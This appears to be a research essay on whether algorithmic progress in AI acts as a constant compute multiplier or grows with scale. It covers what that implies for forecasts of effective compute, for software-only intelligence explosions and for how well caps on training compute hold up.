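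The factor of 12.0 can't directly account for the gap between 3,360× and 22,000×, because the regression measured loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text, while recent datasets favor educational pages that help with exam-like questions. Such a dataset can greatly improve benchmark scores but only slightly improve predictions of old newspaper text, so data gains in the regression could be much smaller than 12×.

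The researchers also warn that the balance may differ at larger scale. A small model has little capacity and benefits greatly from careful filtering, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality than with many passes over a small, clean dataset. Many changes to model recipes are meant to keep large training runs stable or reduce the compute needed for long contexts, and they bring little or no gain at 10^19 FLOP. Both effects would make the experiment overstate the importance of data at the frontier. The researchers suggest repeating it with more compute to see which of the two kinds of improvement depends more on scale.

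## What each reading implies for forecasts of effective compute

Training compute grew quickly over the past decade, so gains from new algorithms came alongside gains from running old algorithms at larger scale. A forecaster who doesn't separate the two can still extend the trend correctly, as long as compute keeps growing at the same pace. The two readings give different forecasts once that pace changes, and the forecasts differ most if AI systems improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips.

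### Growth rates under the two readings

Write effective compute as

X = C·m(C, t),

where C is physical training compute and m is the compute multiplier, over some reference algorithm, of the best algorithms known at time t. If every innovation is a constant factor, m depends only on t, and the logarithmic growth rates of C and m add. With compute growing 4.1× a year and algorithms improving 3× a year, effective compute grows 12.3× a year. If compute stopped growing, it would still grow 3× a year.

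If m instead grows as C^δ, then

X ∝ C^(1+δ),

and effective compute grows faster than physical compute without any new discovery. For two pure power laws with the same floor, 1 + δ is the ratio of the current algorithm's scaling exponent to the reference algorithm's. In general both things happen at once, and the logarithmic growth rate of m is

g_m = a + δ·g_C,

where g_C is the growth rate of compute and a is the contribution of new discoveries. Estimates from historical data measure g_m, but only a remains when compute stops growing.

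The series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that Gundlach and colleagues consider gives a value for δ. The multiplier over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1×, and nothing new is discovered along the way, so

δ = ln 1.63 / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35.

If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, the multiplier would grow by only 27% a year, since 2^0.35 ≈ 1.27. If compute stopped growing, so would the multiplier. The table compares this with a forecast that treats the 63% as a steady flow of discoveries.

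| Compute growth per year | Effective compute after five years, if the 63% comes from discoveries | Effective compute after five years, if it comes from scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 13,000× | 13,000× |
| 2× | 370× | 110× |
| none | 12× | 1× |

The true split probably lies between the two columns. If measured progress is 3× a year, a common estimate, and δ is 0.35, growing compute accounts for a factor of 1.63 a year and discoveries for the remaining 1.84. Freezing compute would then cut the logarithmic rate of progress by a little under half. This split is rough because δ depends on the LSTM's poorly measured exponent. If that exponent were 0.072 instead of 0.067, δ would be about 0.24.

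Forecasters can also count the gain from scale twice. Effective compute X, when measured against LSTMs, has to be used in the LSTM's scaling law, where X^(−0.067) becomes C^(−0.090), almost exactly the Transformer's curve. A forecaster who put the same X into the Transformer's law, with its exponent of 0.089, would get C^(−0.12) and expect ten times the compute to remove 24% of the reducible loss instead of 19%.

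### When a steeper curve overtakes a constant gain

A steeper slope eventually beats any constant factor, but it can take a long time. Chen and colleagues project that their grown model's multiplier will rise from 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP to 2.7 at 10^25. That is only a 1.74-fold increase over five orders of magnitude of compute, which corresponds to δ ≈ 0.048. With compute growing 4.1× a year, it would take about eight years, so the steeper slope raises the multiplier by about 7% a year. Two constant-factor improvements of 1.4×, each the size of Muon's measured gain over AdamW, would immediately give a developer 1.96× if their gains multiplied.

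Suppose that an innovation changes only the slope, so that its multiplier is 1 at some starting budget C_s and (C/C_s)^δ above it. It overtakes a constant factor K when

C/C_s = K^(1/δ).

For K = 1.4, the results are:

| Source of δ | δ | Extra compute needed | Years at 4.1× a year | Years at 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grown model over standard transformer | 0.048 | 1,100× | 5 | 10 |
| Mixture of experts over dense model (Tian and colleagues) | 0.10 | 29× | 2.4 | 4.9 |
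| Transformer over LSTM | 0.35 | 2.6× | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The grown model's multiplier starts above 1 and passes 1.4 at around 10^19 FLOP, far below the budget of any commercial model. So a developer deciding whether to adopt it today should care mostly about this initial advantage. The slope matters more for a forecast a decade ahead, which relies on a long extrapolation.

Among the innovations in the table, only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers has a δ large enough to dominate a forecast of a few years. Treating the grown model's gain as constant would put a forecast off by a factor of about 1.4 after five years of growth at the present pace, which is small compared with the uncertainty about overall algorithmic progress.

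### How forecasting models treat algorithms

Many forecasts use the constant-factor reading without discussing it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth of hardware performance, investment and algorithmic efficiency into a single rate of about 10× a year. Gundlach and colleagues list *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, and GATE, an economic model of AI automation, among the forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains regardless of compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the AI Futures Project's model as a version of a standard economic model in which research effort sets the pace of discovery. The two descriptions are compatible because, in such a model, each discovery multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs, even if the pace of research changes.

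Other forecasts tie algorithmic progress to compute growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that physical training compute will grow 10,000-fold in a decade and that growth in algorithmic efficiency will keep its past ratio to compute growth. Efficiency then rises by a factor of about 1,000, and effective compute rises ten-million-fold. The more exact efficiency figure, 835×, corresponds to a δ of 0.73, twice the value from the LSTM comparison. But the forecast uses the ratio only to extrapolate the trend, since it also allows for algorithmic progress to accelerate without more hardware once AI does the research.

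Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a causal reason for the link. They assume that progress depends on the compute E available for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ)·E^λ.

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a positive φ means that ideas get harder to find. When E grows at a constant exponential rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/φ times that rate. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow at the same rate, effective compute is proportional to C^(1+λ/φ). This has the same form as C^(1+δ), even though each algorithm in the model only multiplies compute by a constant factor.

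The two mechanisms would look the same in historical data, but they would lead to different outcomes if a developer stopped enlarging its biggest training run and kept buying chips for experiments. Algorithms would continue to improve in Whitfill and colleagues' model, whereas progress would stop if all of it came from running old algorithms at larger scale.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they expect AI to complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates are probably too late,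 because they assume the time horizon doubles every seven months, and the more recent range in *Efficiency vs Capability* is four to seven months. The proportional slowdown is the same whatever the initial doubling time.

They also tested whether model families with different algorithms have the same slope. Within Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, a single slope between log compute and log time horizon explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for the ratio of data to parameters. So the two recipes seem to differ mainly by a constant factor. Both are dense Transformers, however, so this is little evidence about new architectures.

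Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and fitted

capability = k·ln C + b.

Under the constant-factor reading, algorithmic progress raises the scaling line's intercept, b, without changing its slope, k. The yearly compute saving is then e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly rise in b, so a small error in k changes the estimated saving a lot. With k = 0.20, estimated from the Llama 2 models, the saving is about 4× a year. With k = 0.12, from Llama 3.1, it is about 30×.

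These numbers more likely reflect the training data than a slower rise in capability with compute in the newer family. All sizes of Llama 3.1 trained on the same data, which would leave the largest model short of tokens for its size and flatten the line. Ho and colleagues recognize that innovations might change k itself, which would make the saving depend on scale. They did not have enough frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute to check this.

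### Software-only acceleration at fixed compute

If AI systems can do AI research, better algorithms produce more or better AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. In the standard models, whether this loop speeds up or slows down with a fixed stock of chips depends on a parameter r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

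Economists estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If part of the efficiency gain came from larger training runs, this method overestimates r because it attributes that part to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses 3× a year for both rates, so r = 1. Counting only the 1.84× a year of efficiency growth that would remain at fixed compute lowers r to about 0.56.

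That paper's condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on how much research effort rises as models improve. With r = 1, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, has to raise research effort by at least 15%. With r = 0.56, the threshold is 28%. The paper's rough estimate is that each point has raised research effort by 9% since coding agents launched, and the effect appears to be rising.

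Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise skeptical of bottlenecks, but it concedes that if algorithms would improve half as fast at constant training compute, r halves, and this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Forethought's separate notes on scale-dependent algorithms support the figure of one half with an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the compute frontier and about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. But even the slower rate came almost entirely from the one-time switch to Transformers, so the true fraction may be lower than half.

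Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out a correction in the other direction. Many estimates of r assume progress of 3× a year, but his best guess is 10×, which would raise r. He doesn't know which correction is larger. On balance he considers a software explosion less likely than he used to, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability* shows that the answer strongly affects forecasts of a software explosion, which occurs in 49% of its simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all other inputs combined. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fastest fifth. The model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, so a limit on training compute would be an additional obstacle.

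An extreme version of that obstacle appears in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Forecasters usually take capability to be A·T, the product of algorithmic quality and training compute. The appendix replaces this with

capability = min(A, T)·T.

Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² until someone builds more compute, even if automated researchers keep finding better algorithms.

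There are good replies to the compute argument. If compute is frozen, the gains from old innovations stop growing, but a new innovation immediately delivers its full multiplier at the current scale. If nobody had found the Transformer until training runs reached 10^22 FLOP, its discovery would have brought a gain of several hundredfold at once, according to Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. Larger budgets may also open up methods that aren't available at smaller ones, according to Forethought's notes. There could therefore be more to discover in an explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP than in one that began at 10^27. Researchers with a fixed budget would also have a reason to look for methods that suit it. Ho suggests that better training data, such as new reinforcement-learning environments, may not need more training compute.

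These replies show that rapid progress at fixed compute is possible, but they don't make the estimates of r reliable, because those estimates are based on a period when compute was growing.

Steven Byrnes draws a different lesson in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He thinks the small gains since 2018 show that researchers quickly come close to the best efficiency their approach allows. For language models, that would leave automated researchers little to find. But Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and if its developers also reach near-peak efficiency quickly, it could go from unimpressive to superhuman very suddenly. He doesn't consider the analogy with language models strong evidence, and it relies on his disputed estimate of the gains since 2018.

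### What small experiments can miss

Researchers, human or automated, test most ideas in small training runs because large ones are expensive. One small test is enough if an idea improves compute efficiency by the same factor at every scale, but if the benefit changes with scale, a small test can overestimate or underestimate it for large runs.

Suppose that a new method has a multiplier of 0.8 over the current one at 10^19 FLOP and that the multiplier grows as C^0.048, like the grown model's. A researcher who tested it at that budget would drop it for wasting a fifth of the compute, even though it would break even at about 10^21 FLOP and reach a multiplier of 1.7 at 10^26. Another method might have a multiplier of 1.3 at 10^19 FLOP that shrinks as C^(−0.05). It would pass the same test but fall behind the current method at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and its multiplier would be down to 0.58 at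 10^26.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore argue that limits on compute would make better algorithms both harder to discover and less useful. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho also suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback and training models to reason would have seemed a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

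Large slope changes are easier to find than small ones. According to Forethought's notes, even a badly implemented Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's compute budgets, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, rather than 1,000 times. More compute therefore reduces the skill needed to recognize an innovation with δ = 0.35, but not one with δ = 0.05. The smaller innovation's advantage changes by only 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, and a tuning error can produce a difference of about that size.

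Researchers can also run each test at several compute budgets and extrapolate. Chen and colleagues found the grown model's steeper curve this way, with no run above about 10^20 FLOP. But a series of runs takes more compute than a single test, and each method needs its own tuning. An automated research program that has to measure slopes can therefore try fewer ideas with the same chips, a limit that models of a software explosion usually leave out.

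### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets. They estimate a total gain in the thousands at the frontier, but perhaps 20× at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

The performance gap changes less than these multipliers suggest. If one developer has 100 times the compute of another and both train LSTMs, the smaller developer's reducible loss is 36% higher, since 100^0.067 ≈ 1.36. Switching to Transformers helps both developers but helps the larger one more, raising the difference to 51%.

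Scale dependence also affects how soon a small developer can match today's frontier. If algorithms improve 3× a year at every scale, a developer with a hundredth of the compute catches up with today's best models in a little over four years. If they improve only 1.84× a year at a fixed budget, catching up takes seven and a half years. This delay matters for safety because it is also how long dangerous capabilities take to reach developers with much smaller budgets.

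Scaling laws don't account for distillation, in which small developers train on the outputs of a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example cited by Ho, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation lets followers catch up faster than either estimate above implies, but it can't take them past the model they learn from. It also makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute spent on the larger model.

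### Limits on training compute

Some proposals for controlling advanced AI would cap the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that algorithmic progress undermines such caps. It cites estimates of this progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. At those rates, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap until they could no longer enforce it, for example once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

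How fast a compute cap weakens depends on the progress available below it. Forethought's notes discuss a proposed international limit of 10^24 FLOP. At 3× a year, a model trained at the limit after five years would match one trained today with 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At 1.84× a year, it would match one trained with about 2 × 10^25. If the scale-independent part of progress were only 9% a year, the low figure that *Efficiency vs Capability* considers, the total gain over five years would be about 1.5×, and the cap would hardly weaken.

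The notes conclude that a hard cap would work better than its proponents assumed, and that the case for also restricting algorithmic research is weaker. The opposite policy looks worse. A proposal called *AI 2040* would slow algorithmic progress but let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035. Over those six orders of magnitude, a method with δ = 0.1 over today's algorithms becomes four times as valuable, which gives developers increasing reason to look for it and makes it easier to recognize.

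However, there are reasons not to rely too much on a cap. If only individual training runs are limited, developers can still spend the rest of their compute on experiments, which produce better algorithms in Whitfill and colleagues' model. A lasting cap would also push researchers toward methods that work well just below it, so past progress at small budgets may underestimate future progress under a cap.

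Shortages of chips, power or money would have similar effects without any regulation. Gundlach and colleagues warn that AI progress may be more brittle than it looks, because a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. With δ = 0.35 and no new discoveries, if compute growth fell from 4.1× to 2× a year, effective compute growth would fall from 6.7× to 2.5× a year. Under the constant-factor reading, it would fall only to 3.3×.

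### What effective compute leaves out

Scaling laws describe loss, but most forecasts are about what AI systems can do. The mixture-of-experts and dense models that Tian and colleagues compared had almost the same loss, but the dense model did much better on difficult reasoning tasks. Their effective compute was therefore about equal when measured by loss but clearly unequal when measured by reasoning performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers a larger version of this problem, in which AI improves rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, including optimizing algorithms, but much more slowly at other work. Effective compute for AI research could then accelerate without the wider economy accelerating to match.

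Better data, which Ho credits with much of the recent progress, is hard to assign to either reading. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited in Forethought's notes, reports that filtering helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter. For such an improvement, δ is negative, and a forecaster who measured its benefit in small runs would overestimate its benefit at the frontier.

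No one has measured reinforcement learning's multiplier as a function of compute. Forethought's analysis predicts that it depends on scale, because a model has to solve a problem sometimes before training can reinforce the solution, and small models often never do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a 10× increase in pretraining compute. Those models also use far more compute to answer each question, which C doesn't include.

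Inference compute can grow even when training compute does not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* separately forecasts that it will grow 2.5× a year, or 10,000-fold in a decade. If a cap or shortage froze the size of training runs, the gains from scaling up old pretraining algorithms would end, but developers could still improve their systems by running them for longer on each task or by running more copies.
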